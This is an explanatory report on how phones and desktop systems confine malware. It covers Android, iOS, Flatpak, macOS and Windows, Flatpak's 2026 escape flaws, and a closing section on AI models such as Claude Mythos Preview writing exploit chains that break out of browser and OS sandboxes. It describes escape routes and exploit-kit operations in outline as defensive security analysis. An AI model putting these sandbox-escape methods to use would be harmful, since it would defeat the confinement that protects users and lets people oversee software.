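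This check works partly because of the permission model. An Android app has to declare in advance which permissions it might request, so a scanner can treat an unusual combination as a warning sign before the app runs. The password stealer in the free image editor did not have to declare any permissions, because Windows automatically gave it the user's access. Confinement therefore gives detectors useful evidence, as well as limiting what the malware they miss can do.

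Confinement also restricts scanners that don't come with the phone. An antivirus app from another company is an ordinary app, with its own user ID and sandbox. Android treats the code of installed apps as public, so the antivirus app can examine that code, but it can't read other apps' private data. It also can't remove an app without asking the user.

Apple's iOS confines apps in much the same way as Android, with a private folder for each app, permission prompts at the time of use and a picker for photos, but it goes further. An ordinary iPhone app can't read other apps' code, so it can't scan them. Security companies' iPhone apps do other things instead, such as blocking dangerous websites. iOS also has no equivalent of the accessibility services that let one Android app operate another, so PromptSpy's method wouldn't carry over directly.

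Apple does most of the detection itself, by reviewing apps and refusing to run code without an approved signature. Malware on an iPhone can't abuse a scanner's wide access, because no ordinary app has such access. But when malware does get past Apple, the owner and outside researchers have fewer ways to find it. Disabled users also have fewer accessibility tools from other companies to choose from.

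### How often harmful apps get onto phones

Google's last good comparison of how often phones have harmful apps installed is several years old. *Introducing the Android Ecosystem Security Transparency Report* (2018) found at least one harmful app on 0.08% of phones that used only Google Play in the first three quarters of 2018, compared with about 0.68% of phones that also installed apps from elsewhere. Both figures had fallen slightly since 2017, from 0.09% and about 0.82%.

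In October 2020 Google removed this comparison from its charts. The current chart, in Google's *Android ecosystem security*, counts only harmful apps from Google Play. For other sources, Google now gives a ratio. In August 2025 Google (2025) reported finding over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources", such as websites, than on Google Play. By the following spring the ratio was over 90, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). Google uses this ratio to argue for making developers register their identities, which gives Google more control over what people install.

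Neither announcement explains how the ratio was calculated. It could compare numbers of apps, numbers of installations or the share of installations that were harmful, and these can differ greatly. The two announcements also describe the sources slightly differently. The rise from 50 to 90 may therefore reflect a change in counting as much as a change in risk.

Google kept 1.75 million apps that broke its rules out of Google Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024, and banned about 80,000 developer accounts, down from 158,000, heise online reports. Google says the numbers fell because its measures deter criminals. Outside the store, Play Protect identified 27 million new malicious apps in 2025, roughly double the 13 million in 2024. AI might have contributed to the rise by making variants easier to produce, but better scanning would also raise the count. Either could happen without an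 increase in the number of victims.

Such figures don't show how much store review, scanning and confinement each contribute. Suppose criminals submit 1,000 malicious apps to a store. Fifty will remain on people's phones if review stops 900 and scanning later removes 50, or if review stops 500 and scanning removes 450. The published rate would also be the same whether confinement made those 50 almost harmless or hardly affected them, because it measures how many harmful apps are on phones, not how much harm they do.

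Confinement can still affect the rate indirectly. Google found fewer harmful apps on phones with newer versions of Android, and partly credited changes that made it harder for an app to gain extra powers and resist removal. But it also credited security updates and training for developers. People who install apps from outside Google Play may also take more risks, or live where Google's store isn't available. And Google counts harmful apps with its own scanner, so the count omits any the scanner misses.

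*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), a large outside study, found much higher numbers than Google's. It used records from 12 million Android devices whose owners had installed a security company's product. Between June and September 2019, 10% to 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, depending on how many scanners had to flag an app before it counted. Much of the gap comes from the study's definition of "unwanted", which includes aggressive advertising as well as malware. The study also counted detected apps whether or not they stayed on the phone.

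The differences between sources were smaller than Google's ratios suggest. About 0.6% of installations from Google Play were of unwanted apps, compared with 3.2% from other app stores and 3.8% from the web. An app from the web was therefore about six times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play, though some other stores, including Amazon's, were nearly as safe as Google's. Google Play still accounted for 67% of all unwanted installations because 87% of all installations came from there. Android Authority (2026) similarly complains that Google's new rules for outside apps do nothing about the malware in Google's own store.

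Kotzias and colleagues conclude that Android devices encountered unwanted software at least as often as Windows computers did. This is evidence against the idea that phones have solved malware, but it is mainly a finding about store review and scanning. A torch app that could access only its own folder and a program that copied every password on a Windows computer each count as one encounter. Measuring what confinement adds would require comparing the losses that follow an infection on each kind of device.

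## How well does Flatpak confine programs on a desktop computer?

Flatpak, a system for installing and confining desktop programs on Linux, can keep a malicious program away from nearly all of its user's files. But in a survey using data from 2020 and 2021, about four in ten Flatpak programs came with permissions broad enough to let them leave the sandbox without exploiting any flaw. Flatpak's own code has also had serious flaws, including one in 2026 that let any Flatpak program reach all the user's files.

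### Why a desktop program can read everything

When a program tries to open a file, Linux, like Windows, checks whose account the program is running under, but not which program it is. The free image editor from the earlier example therefore has the same ambient authority as the browser and can open the browser's password store. In *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux*, Dunlap, Enck and Reaves (2022) add that a traditional Linux program can copy the cookies that keep someone logged in to websites, and can use attached devices such as a webcam.

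Android separates apps by giving each one its own user ID. Flatpak instead runs a program under the user's account and changes what the program can see. This approach comes from servers, as Auxier (2023) explains in *Flatpak*. Server operators had long used containers, which package a program with everything it needs and limit its access to the machine. Flatpak brought that technology to the desktop in 2015.

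### How Flatpak builds the sandbox

Each Flatpak program has a manifest, a file that lists its permissions among other things. A packager writes it, and this is often a different person from the program's developer. For the image editor, the permissions might be:

```
--share=network
--socket=wayland
--filesystem=home
```

These lines let the editor use the internet, show windows on the screen and open anything in the home folder.

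When the user starts the editor, Flatpak passes the permissions to a small program called bubblewrap, which sets up the sandbox before any of the editor's code runs. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a group of programs a private view of part of the system. The editor's view of the files contains its own program files, some shared libraries and a folder for its own data. Without the third line of the manifest, the rest of the home folder is missing from that view, so an attempt to open the browser's password store fails as if the file didn't exist. The editor's list of running programs contains only its own. Without the first line, the editor has no network connection except one back to itself.

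The editor still shares the kernel with every other program, so Flatpak stops it from making some risky system calls, such as the one debugging tools use to take control of another program.

Linux programs also send each other requests over a message bus called D-Bus. An unfiltered connection to the bus would undo much of the sandbox, because the editor could get an unconfined program to do things that the sandbox stops it from doing itself. Flatpak therefore filters the editor's messages and passes on only those to services that the manifest names. A packager can request access to the whole bus instead, but Dunlap and colleagues found that only about 2% of Flatpak programs had broad access to the bus that connects the user's programs, and none had broad access to the bus for system services.

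A program with no access to the home folder can still open files through a portal, a service that runs outside the sandbox. When the user clicks "Open" in an editor, for example, the editor asks the portal for a file. The portal lists the user's files in a window that the editor can't see or control, then hands over only the file the user picks. Photo and document pickers on phones use the same idea.

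But the program has to use the portal. If it was written to browse the disk itself, someone has to change its code, which a packager who isn't the developer usually can't do. Many programs also depend on a shared framework for their file windows. The workplace chat program Slack, for example, runs on Electron. By 2022, Electron's developers had been discussing a suitable file picker for five years.

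### One image editor with three sets of permissions

Suppose the password-stealing editor comes in three versions: an ordinary Linux program, a Flatpak with the permissions listed above, and the same Flatpak without access to the home folder, so it has to use portals. All three can use the internet, and the browser is an ordinary program that keeps its passwords in the home folder.

| Target | Ordinary program | Flatpak with the home folder | Flatpak with portals only |
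|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph the user opens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other photographs and documents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passwords saved in the browser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Files on a plugged-in backup disk | Yes | Only after leaving the sandbox | No |
| Pictures from the webcam | Yes | Only after leaving the sandbox | Only if the user agrees |
| Running code outside the sandbox | Already outside | Yes, without exploiting a flaw | Only by exploiting a flaw |

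A Flatpak program that can read and write the home folder is barely more confined than an ordinary program. It can immediately read the passwords stored there. It can also escape the sandbox by changing settings files that determine what other programs run, so that they run its code without any confinement.

Making the home folder read-only would stop the editor from escaping the sandbox by changing settings files, but it could still copy every password and document and send them away. Removing network access instead would stop it from sending anything directly, but it could still change the settings files and send the data from outside the sandbox. To prevent the theft, the packager has to withhold access to the home folder.

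Some packagers of honest programs also request broad access to users' files. In 2020 the manifest for Inkscape, a popular drawing program, requested access to nearly all the files on the computer, though not to the network. An attacker who took over Inkscape with a malicious drawing would have had the same access.

### What permissions programs really get

Dunlap and colleagues measured how common such permissions are. In September 2020 they downloaded all 919 programs from Flathub, the main Flatpak store, and all 2,264 from the store for Snap, a rival system from the company behind Ubuntu Linux. They found 283 programs in both stores and compared each one's permissions as a Flatpak and as a Snap.

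A sandbox is tamperproof if its permissions give the program no way to run code outside it. By that standard, 58.3% of the Flatpaks and 90.1% of the Snaps had tamperproof sandboxes. The other 41.7% of Flatpaks could write to the whole home folder (14.1%) or to nearly all the user's files (27.6%). Only four of the 283 Flatpaks asked for read-only access to either.

Most of the gap between the two systems comes from how their designs treat hidden files, whose names begin with a dot and where Linux programs keep their settings. Flatpak makes whole folders visible, so a program given access to the home folder can also see the hidden files in it. Snap checks each file's path against a list of rules, and its permission for the home folder excludes hidden files. The 9.9% of Snaps that failed were in "classic" mode, which has no confinement and requires the store's approval.

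A tamperproof sandbox can still leave a lot exposed. About 78% of the confined Snaps asked for access to the home folder, so a malicious one could have copied the user's documents, though not passwords that the browser keeps in a hidden folder. The test also slightly favoured Snap. A Snap with access to the home folder can replace programs that the user keeps there, which might let it escape the sandbox, but the researchers excluded this case because it depends on the user. Most of Snap's protections also need AppArmor, a part of Linux that some versions, such as Fedora, don't use.

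The researchers also assumed that Flatpak and Snap enforce permissions correctly. They did not audit bubblewrap, so 58.3% is the share of Flatpaks that would have been contained if Flatpak had no flaws.

The permissions did seem to be improving. Between September 2020 and July 2021, about 30% of the programs changed theirs, and around 90% of the permissions that packagers added were narrow. Signal's desktop messenger, for example, replaced access to the whole home folder with access to a few named folders. Flatpak has since blocked another way to escape confinement that the researchers described, in which a program with access to the home folder could rewrite its own permissions. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the exact share today, but packagers can still choose to give a program access to the whole home folder.

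### When two packagers disagree

Comparing the same program in two stores also shows how often packagers get permissions wrong. About three-quarters of the programs had at least one type of access in one store that they lacked in the other. Much of this was harmless. For example, 68 programs differed only in permissions needed to communicate with the desktop, such as access to certain settings that Snaps must request but Flatpaks get automatically.

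The differences in file and network access were more telling, so an expert tried out the programs concerned to see which packager was right.

| Error | Flatpak | Snap |
|---|---|---|
| Too little access to files | 10 | 7 |
| Too much access to files | 2 | 13 |
| Too little access to the network | 9 | 0 |
| Too much access to the network | 5 | 37 |

Dunlap and colleagues found that 17 programs had too little access to files and 15 had too much. For the network, 42 programs had access they didn't need and nine lacked access they needed. Their claim that the two kinds of error were almost equally common is therefore true for files but not for the network. Fifteen of the unnecessary network permissions were in Snaps from KDE, a large family of Linux programs. These Snaps all asked for the same permissions, probably because somebody had copied one list to all of them.

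These are minimum figures, because the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both packagers made. Inkscape, for instance, had broad access to files in both stores.

Users usually don't notice when a program has too much access, but they notice at once when it has too little. The Snap of Mr. Rescue, a firefighting game, could read the player's home folder, yet it worked just as well and still kept its scores after the expert removed that permission. The Flatpak of the password manager NordPass offered to import a file of passwords, but its file window showed only the inside of the sandbox, so the user had to move the file there by hand. Saltzer and Schroeder described this difference in 1975. It gives packagers a reason to grant more access than a program needs, because users rarely complain about access they don't notice.

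### Is it fair to call Flatpak a sandbox?

Critics say that such generous permissions make the word "sandbox" misleading. *Flatpak is not a sandbox* (2022) makes this argument, though it calls bubblewrap "quite solid" and praises portals. It objects that Flatpak tries to isolate programs without removing any of their features, which it says can't be done. A word processor that could open only files in the Documents folder would be fairly well confined, but sooner or later someone will want to edit a file stored elsewhere.

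To test this, the critic installed ten popular Flatpaks, including browsers, document viewers and messengers, and simulated an attacker who had already taken over each one. The attacker could escape from all ten within seconds, using well-known methods that need no new flaw. Five of the programs could write to the home folder. The other five kept the home folder reasonably safe, but the attacker could escape through X11, the older of the two systems that Linux uses to display windows.

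X11, a display system from the 1980s, lets any program connected to it record what the user types in another program's window and send keystrokes to that window. A confined editor with access to X11 could therefore record a password typed into the browser, even if it couldn't open any of the user's files. Wayland, the newer display system, gives each program only the input meant for it.

Dunlap and colleagues didn't count access to X11 as a weakness because, they reasoned, a program can't use it to eavesdrop on others if the computer runs Wayland. But the critic's computer was running Wayland. Wayland supports older programs by running a copy of X11 for them, and those programs can still spy on and control each other, though not programs that use Wayland directly. A user who has moved entirely to newer programs is therefore well protected, but may not be if they still keep one old terminal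 window open. Counting X11 would have lowered the survey's 58.3%.

A packager can limit the problem by allowing X11 only on computers that don't have Wayland. Packagers had done this for three of the ten programs, and the X11 method failed against those three, but all three could write to the home folder. So packagers already knew how to prevent each kind of escape, but they hadn't prevented both in any of the ten programs.

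Flatpak's defenders reply that strict defaults would drive programs away. If Flathub refused every program that needed the home folder, many developers would not rewrite their file windows, and their users would install the ordinary version, which has no sandbox. Dunlap and colleagues also worry that users frustrated by a program with too little access might look for a less secure copy. They blame weak sandboxes on the people who write the permissions, since Flatpak's design allows much stricter ones. Even the critic thinks loose defaults are reasonable for a system mainly meant to distribute programs, and accepts that Flatpak's core developers don't oversell the sandbox.

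That is a good defence of the defaults, but not of the label "sandboxed". People used to phones, where apps can't read each other's data, will expect the same from a "sandboxed" program on a laptop, and they would have been wrong about 40% of the time for the Flatpaks in the survey. The critic proposes an optional strict mode with a visible button, so that users know when the sandbox is on and which features they lose.

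Users can tighten a program's permissions with a command or with a free program called Flatseal. *Flatpak is not a sandbox* warns against relying on this, because a user who overlooks one way out may be no safer than before. It also says that a sandbox with known ways out gives no meaningful protection. This seems too strong. It is about right for programs that can access the home folder, since any attacker can look up the extra step needed to escape and an AI model can write it. But some programs can access neither the home folder nor X11, and the claim is wrong about them.

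The critic also raises a problem that better permissions wouldn't fix. Flatpak confines a program from outside, so the program keeps every permission it needs at any point for as long as it runs. A program that confines itself can give up access it no longer needs. The document viewer Zathura, for example, reads its settings and then gives up most of its system calls before it opens a document, which might be malicious. This is like Fred Schneider's rule that a program may send messages only until it first reads a file. Web browsers go further and handle web pages in processes that have almost no access and must request everything else from another part of the browser. But self-confinement protects people only from attacks on programs whose developers are honest. The developers of the password-stealing editor wouldn't have confined it, so protection against malware has to come from a wrapper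 like Flatpak.

### Flaws in Flatpak itself

A bug in Flatpak can let a program escape the sandbox even if its permissions are perfect. In April 2024 the developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program run code outside the sandbox. A program can ask a portal to restart it later with a particular command, and Flatpak could pass part of that command to bubblewrap as options. The fix marks where bubblewrap's options end.

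A worse flaw became public in April 2026. Flatpak's developers warned that "every Flatpak app" could read and write any of the user's files and run code outside the sandbox (reproduced in Solar Designer, 2026, *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078*). One of Flatpak's portals lets a program share some of its files with a new sandbox. The portal accepted symbolic links, which are files that point to another location on the disk, without checking that the program was allowed to access that location. The portals-only version of the image editor could have used this flaw to get the passwords.

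Flatpak 1.16.4 fixed the flaw, but the fix caused new problems, so the developers had to release 1.16.5. The only other remedy was to turn the portal off, which could make programs misbehave. Version 1.16.4 also fixed a flaw that let any Flatpak program delete files outside its sandbox. Flatpak hadn't been checking where an old cache file really was before removing it.

There is no sign that criminals used the April flaw before the fix. In the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026), the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" but says that an attacker could automate it. Ubuntu's *CVE 2026 34078* rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Yet Ubuntu announced the fix for three older releases still in wide use only on 10 September, five months after the flaw became public (*USN-8741-1*). The version numbers suggest that the fix came through Ubuntu's extended support,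 for which users have to register, so some computers may have gone without it for longer.

Version 1.18.1 fixed ten more flaws in August, according to *Flatpak 1.18.1 fixes multiple vulnerabilities* (McVittie, 2026). One of them was another escape that gave access to all the user's files. The developers believe every older version had at least nine of the ten. Eight had the same general cause as the April flaw. Flatpak followed a link or file path that led somewhere it shouldn't. Only one was a memory error, the type of mistake people usually associate with hacking.

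In September, Flatpak's developers updated bubblewrap and the message-bus filter (Linuxiac, *Flatpak 1.18.3 Released With Security and Regression Fixes*, 2026). Six days later they fixed six more flaws, some of which affected the sandbox or access to files (Linuxiac, *Flatpak 1.18.4 Released With Fixes for Six Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). On 24 November, Linuxiac's *Flatpak 1.18.6 Patches Two Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported another two, which could let a malicious program escape the sandbox or take control of the whole computer. This brings the total to at least 22 flaws in eight months.

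Most of the August flaws were already present in older versions of Flatpak but hadn't been reported, so they don't show that Flatpak became less safe in 2026. People now seem to be searching much harder. Sebastian Wick, who published the April warnings for the Flatpak project, found five of the August flaws. AISLE, a company that builds AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, is credited with another, though the announcement doesn't say whether AI found it. Still, so many mistakes of one kind suggest that more remain, and users whose version of Linux is slow to deliver updates are exposed to the published flaws until the fixes arrive.

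Confinement therefore needs regular updates too, which weakens Ranum's point that having to update is a sign of a bad defence. But unlike a new signature, a fix to a portal stops every program that relies on the flaw, including variants not yet written.

### What macOS and Windows do

On macOS, programs from Apple's own store run in a sandbox. Programs from elsewhere don't have to, but since 2019 they have needed the user's permission to open the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, and they also need it to use the camera or microphone. A free image editor from a website would therefore need permission to search the user's documents. That request would seem reasonable from an image editor, though, and granting it gives the program the whole folder, whereas a Flatpak portal gives it one file.

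Windows is further behind, but Microsoft plans something similar. In February 2026 it announced in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* that Windows would ask before a program uses "your files, camera or microphone" or installs other software the user didn't intend to have. Users will be able to review and change their answers later. Microsoft also plans to let only properly signed programs run by default, with exceptions that the user or an administrator can allow. The signing rule is closer to Ranum's list of approved programs than to confinement, and criminals can get signatures, as the makers of Recipe Lister did.

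Microsoft gave no dates and said it would introduce the changes in phases, so that existing programs keep working. In the first of these changes, *Windows 11 Insider Experimental Preview Build 26340.9233* (2026), a test version from August, lets users decide which desktop programs may use their camera, microphone and location. Previously, a single setting covered all traditional desktop programs. A program now has to ask the first time it wants one of these, but programs that already had access keep it. Huculak (2026) reports in *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* that the same controls reached a wider group of testers on 30 October, and that some programs may appear in the list under unexpected names because they share parts with others.

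Neither test version includes permission controls for files. A malicious image editor would need permission to switch on the webcam, but could still open the browser's password store without it. File prompts would help far more against password stealers, but they are harder to introduce because nearly all programs open files, while few need the camera, and Windows programs have been free to open any file the user can for decades. If Windows prompts every time, people will learn to click "Allow", as Android's designers feared. If it prompts once and then grants access to the whole home folder, it will repeat the most common mistake in Flatpak's manifests.

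## Can AI break out of the sandbox?

AI models can break out of some sandboxes, and they became much better at it in 2026. In April, Anthropic reported that one of its models had combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The same model found a flaw in software that isolates virtual machines, but couldn't turn it into a working attack. Criminals have used sandbox escapes against ordinary iPhone owners, mostly with ready-made kits that fail on an up-to-date phone.

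### What confinement rests on

A sandbox is only as secure as the software that enforces it. For Android apps and Flatpak programs, that software is mainly the kernel, and a single kernel flaw can give a confined program access to every file.

Browsers also rely on a broker, a more privileged process that handles requests from the confined processes that run websites. If the broker mishandles a request, a malicious website may take over the broker and access most of what the user can. Flatpak's portals do a similar job and have had similar flaws.

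A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The program that runs it, the virtual machine monitor, isolates it from the real computer. Malware that takes over the simulated computer's kernel still controls only that computer, and needs a flaw in the monitor to get out. Cloud companies rely on this isolation to run programs from customers who don't trust each other on the same hardware.

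The number of flaws an attacker needs also depends on where the attack starts. A malicious website needs one flaw in the browser just to run its own code on the processor. The free image editor's code is already running because the user installed it, so its makers only need to escape the sandbox.

### Why a flaw is not yet an escape

A flaw is a mistake in a program that might let an attacker do something forbidden. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, for example to run the attacker's own instructions. A complete chain combines exploits to get the attacker through every layer between the starting point and the goal.

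Most flaws never become part of an exploit chain. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a flaw in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code usually gets an attacker only into a sandboxed process for one site. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rates a flaw as serious if the crash it causes looks exploitable, generally without building an exploit to check. The number of serious flaws therefore doesn't measure how many ways there are to break in.

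Suppose an exploit chain needs four flaws, one at each layer, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw at each. If the layers are independent, the chance of completing the chain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance at each layer to 50%, the overall chance rises to 1 in 16, which is 625 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model that gets somewhat better at each step can get far better at completing whole chains. Defenders also benefit from chains, because fixing any one of the four flaws breaks the chain.

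### What Claude Mythos Preview did

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests.

| Target | Result | Limit |
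|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 181 working exploits, where Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two | The engine ran alone, outside the browser |
| A web browser | A four-flaw chain that left the browser's and the system's sandboxes | One reported case |
| Linux, from a program already running on it | Nearly a dozen working chains, some of four flaws | The attacker needs a foothold first |
| Linux, over a network | Flaws, but no working exploit after several thousand scans | Layered defences held |
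| A virtual machine monitor | One flaw, but no working exploit | The flaw could still crash the host computer |

Mythos Preview's 181 successful attempts are evidence of great progress on the first step of an attack chain, but they are very little evidence about whether AI can escape the sandbox. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both worked on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws. The target was a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages, in a standalone form that developers use for testing. In a real browser, each exploit would have left the attacker inside the sandbox.

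The four-flaw chain is much better evidence about escapes, though it is less clear how much of this kind of work the model can do alone. Mythos Preview found flaws in several browsers and built the first exploits from them without help. The researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. One result was a web page that let its owner write to the kernel of any visitor's computer.

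On Linux, the model needed less help. The researchers gave it 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked usable. It turned more than half of those into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One exploit, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

Escaping a sandbox differs from taking over Linux from an ordinary account because a confined program can reach less of the kernel. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues explain in detail both need a network-administration privilege that most well-secured machines don't grant, so a tight sandbox might well have stopped them. The researchers say they have other exploits, still secret, that work without this privilege.

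Anthropic benefits if people think its model is powerful, and it could publish few details because developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. It did publish hashes of its secret reports, so outsiders can later check that it had them in April. Mozilla has provided more immediate support by making 12 of its own bug reports public, several of which describe ways out of Firefox's sandbox.

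To find those escapes, Mozilla let the models alter only the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox. This imitates an attacker who already controls a sandboxed process, the same position the image editor is in once installed. These reports are therefore more relevant than the 181 exploits for judging confinement against malware, but they describe possible escapes rather than complete attacks. One escape would work only with a hypothetical second flaw in the code that reads images.

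### Tests since April

Two tests from universities have since measured how well AI models write exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on both. Anthropic ran the model itself, but in one of the tests, ExploitBench, a program scored the exploits and the outside researchers verified the results.

ExploitBench tests AI models on 41 flaws, all since fixed, in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to take full control of V8's process. No other model did this with the standard tools, and the only other success on the leaderboard was two out of 41 with custom software. Mythos Preview had to get through what V8's developers call a "sandbox", an inner wall around the memory that holds a page's data. An attacker who gets through it controls roughly one browser tab and still has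 to escape a separate sandbox that confines the whole process.

ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With two hours per flaw and some protections turned off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%). It succeeded in 226 cases (25%) if exploits of other flaws are included. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.6 were 15 and 36.

These tests are more informative than a list of successes because they also count failures. But they gave the model a known flaw to start from, and neither required a complete chain out of a browser. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models this strong to become widely available in six to 12 months, and the six-month mark passed in November. The leading models have improved since the tests, so the figures probably understate what models can do now.

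### Escapes that criminals already use

A phone owner is more likely to encounter an exploit kit, a package of ready-made exploits that selects which ones to try on each visitor to a website. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit whose 23 exploits form five complete chains and work on iPhones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

In February 2025 Google captured parts of Coruna that a surveillance company's customer was using. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put the kit on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance websites, where it attacked iPhone users from any country and stole from their cryptocurrency wallets. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects a second-hand market.

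Coruna also shows how many layers of defence a modern phone has. The criminals needed, and had, exploits for almost every layer. Five attack the browser engine, and five get past a check that Apple's chips make on memory addresses. Two escape the browser's sandbox, six help take over the kernel, and five defeat a further layer that protects memory even from a compromised kernel.

DarkSword, a newer kit, uses six flaws and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), surveillance companies and suspected state groups have used it since at least November 2025, in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Apple did not know about some of the flaws when attackers began exploiting them, so updating would not always have protected users at first. Apple had fixed all six by iOS 26.3.

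After one of these attacks, a program called GHOSTBLADE copied the victim's messages, stored passwords, location history and health records. No ordinary iPhone app can read all of that. Escaping the sandbox gave the attackers access to most of the phone instead of a single web page.

By late 2026, criminals were buying advertisements to spread such kits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to one operation between May and November, with targets in over 47 countries. These figures measure how widely the operation advertised, not how many people it robbed. Opening the advertised page was enough to compromise a vulnerable iPhone, even if the user didn't download or approve anything.

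The security company iVerify found 1.07 infections for every 1,000 scans by consumers who used its free checks, and 0.7 for every 1,000 on business devices, according to *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026). About three-quarters of all detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. People who suspect an infection are more likely to run a check, which would push the rate up, while attackers who erase their traces would push it down. iVerify also sells protection against spyware, so one in 1,000 is best taken as a rough indication that the problem is no longer confined to diplomats and journalists.

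AI seems to have had little to do with this. Google thinks a model may have written some of the messages in the program that Coruna installs, but Google captured parts of the kit more than a year before Anthropic described a model that could write comparable exploits. The kits do show that an escape can spread far beyond the people who could have written it. A market already exists to distribute new chains if AI makes them easier to write.

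### Which barriers AI wears down

Some protections make an attack tedious, and others remove the route. Carlini and colleagues argue that AI mainly threatens the first kind, which rely on "friction rather than hard barriers", because a model works through tedious steps quickly. They report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

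The article's examples of hard barriers are less convincing. One is kernel address randomisation, which puts the kernel's code and data in unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker doesn't know what to overwrite. But the article also describes several exploits in which Mythos Preview used one flaw to learn the layout and another to carry out the attack. Randomisation looks more like friction than a hard barrier here, because it forces the attacker to find an extra flaw and the model is good at finding flaws.

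Protections built into the processor are harder to classify. Newer chips can attach a small tag to each block of memory and stop any program that uses the wrong tag. With 16 possible tags, a blind guess works about one time in 16, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. A model can't practise these guesses in private, because it has to make each one on the victim's device, where repeated crashes may attract attention.

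However, the model can look for an attack that doesn't depend on luck. The publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. One of ExploitBench's creators and another expert had discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex. Coruna's five ways past Apple's address check also suggest that hardware protection makes exploit chains more expensive but doesn't end the trade in them.

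| Protection | What an attacker needs | How much AI helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Code that is slow and difficult to exploit | Skill and patience | A lot |
| Random memory layout | A further flaw that reveals the layout | Quite a lot |
| Memory tags | Luck on the victim's device, or a way round the tags | Less, but some |
| A design that removes the route | A flaw in the new design | Little so far |

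Firefox is a good example of the last row. Outside researchers had escaped its sandbox several times by altering objects that the privileged process relied on. Mozilla changed the design so that those objects are frozen by default, rather than fixing each case separately. It later found many attempts to escape by this route in the logs of its AI bug hunts, and the frozen objects had stopped them.

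Sandboxes combine two kinds of protection. The first is a hard barrier, such as a rule that the image editor may not open the password store. The system looks up whether access is allowed, and repeated attempts don't change the result. The second is the difficulty of finding flaws in the code that enforces the rule. That code is large and often old, and much of its safety has come from how few people had the skill and time to search it. AI weakens this second protection, so reducing the number of requests that a confined program can make, as Android's filter on system calls does, should stay effective longer than making each request harder to abuse.

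### Whether defenders can find the flaws first

The most hopeful reply is that defenders can run the same models, and the best evidence for it is Firefox. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, but 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of those 423 in a single round, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as serious. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, in code that people and automated tools had searched many times.

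Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. It argues that attackers used to win because they could spend months of expert work on one flaw while defenders had to cover the whole program. If a machine can find every flaw that an expert could, searching the whole program becomes practical and the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla had not seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doesn't expect future models to reveal kinds of flaw that nobody can understand.

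That is plausible for software that doesn't change, but Firefox changes constantly, and new code brings new flaws. Mozilla plans to have models check each change as developers submit it, which would help, but it acknowledges that AI-written code might become too complicated for people to follow. It also admits that it hasn't yet found all the flaws. Mozilla also benefited from getting Mythos Preview before the public did. Defenders who use older models will miss flaws that only newer ones can find.

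Finding flaws is also becoming easier than fixing them. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, contained a flaw for 27 years before Mythos Preview found it in a set of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000. Someone must then understand each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and few projects have that many available. Anthropic paid outside experts to check its reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming volunteers, and this slowed the fixes further.

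A fix protects only the people who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues point out that turning a published fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and a model now does it faster and without help. They conclude that updates need to reach users much sooner, but updates are still slow to reach many devices. In January 2024, Apple fixed the newest of the browser flaws used in the Coruna exploit kit, yet criminals were still paying for advertisements to spread the kit in autumn 2026.

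### A small core that is proved correct

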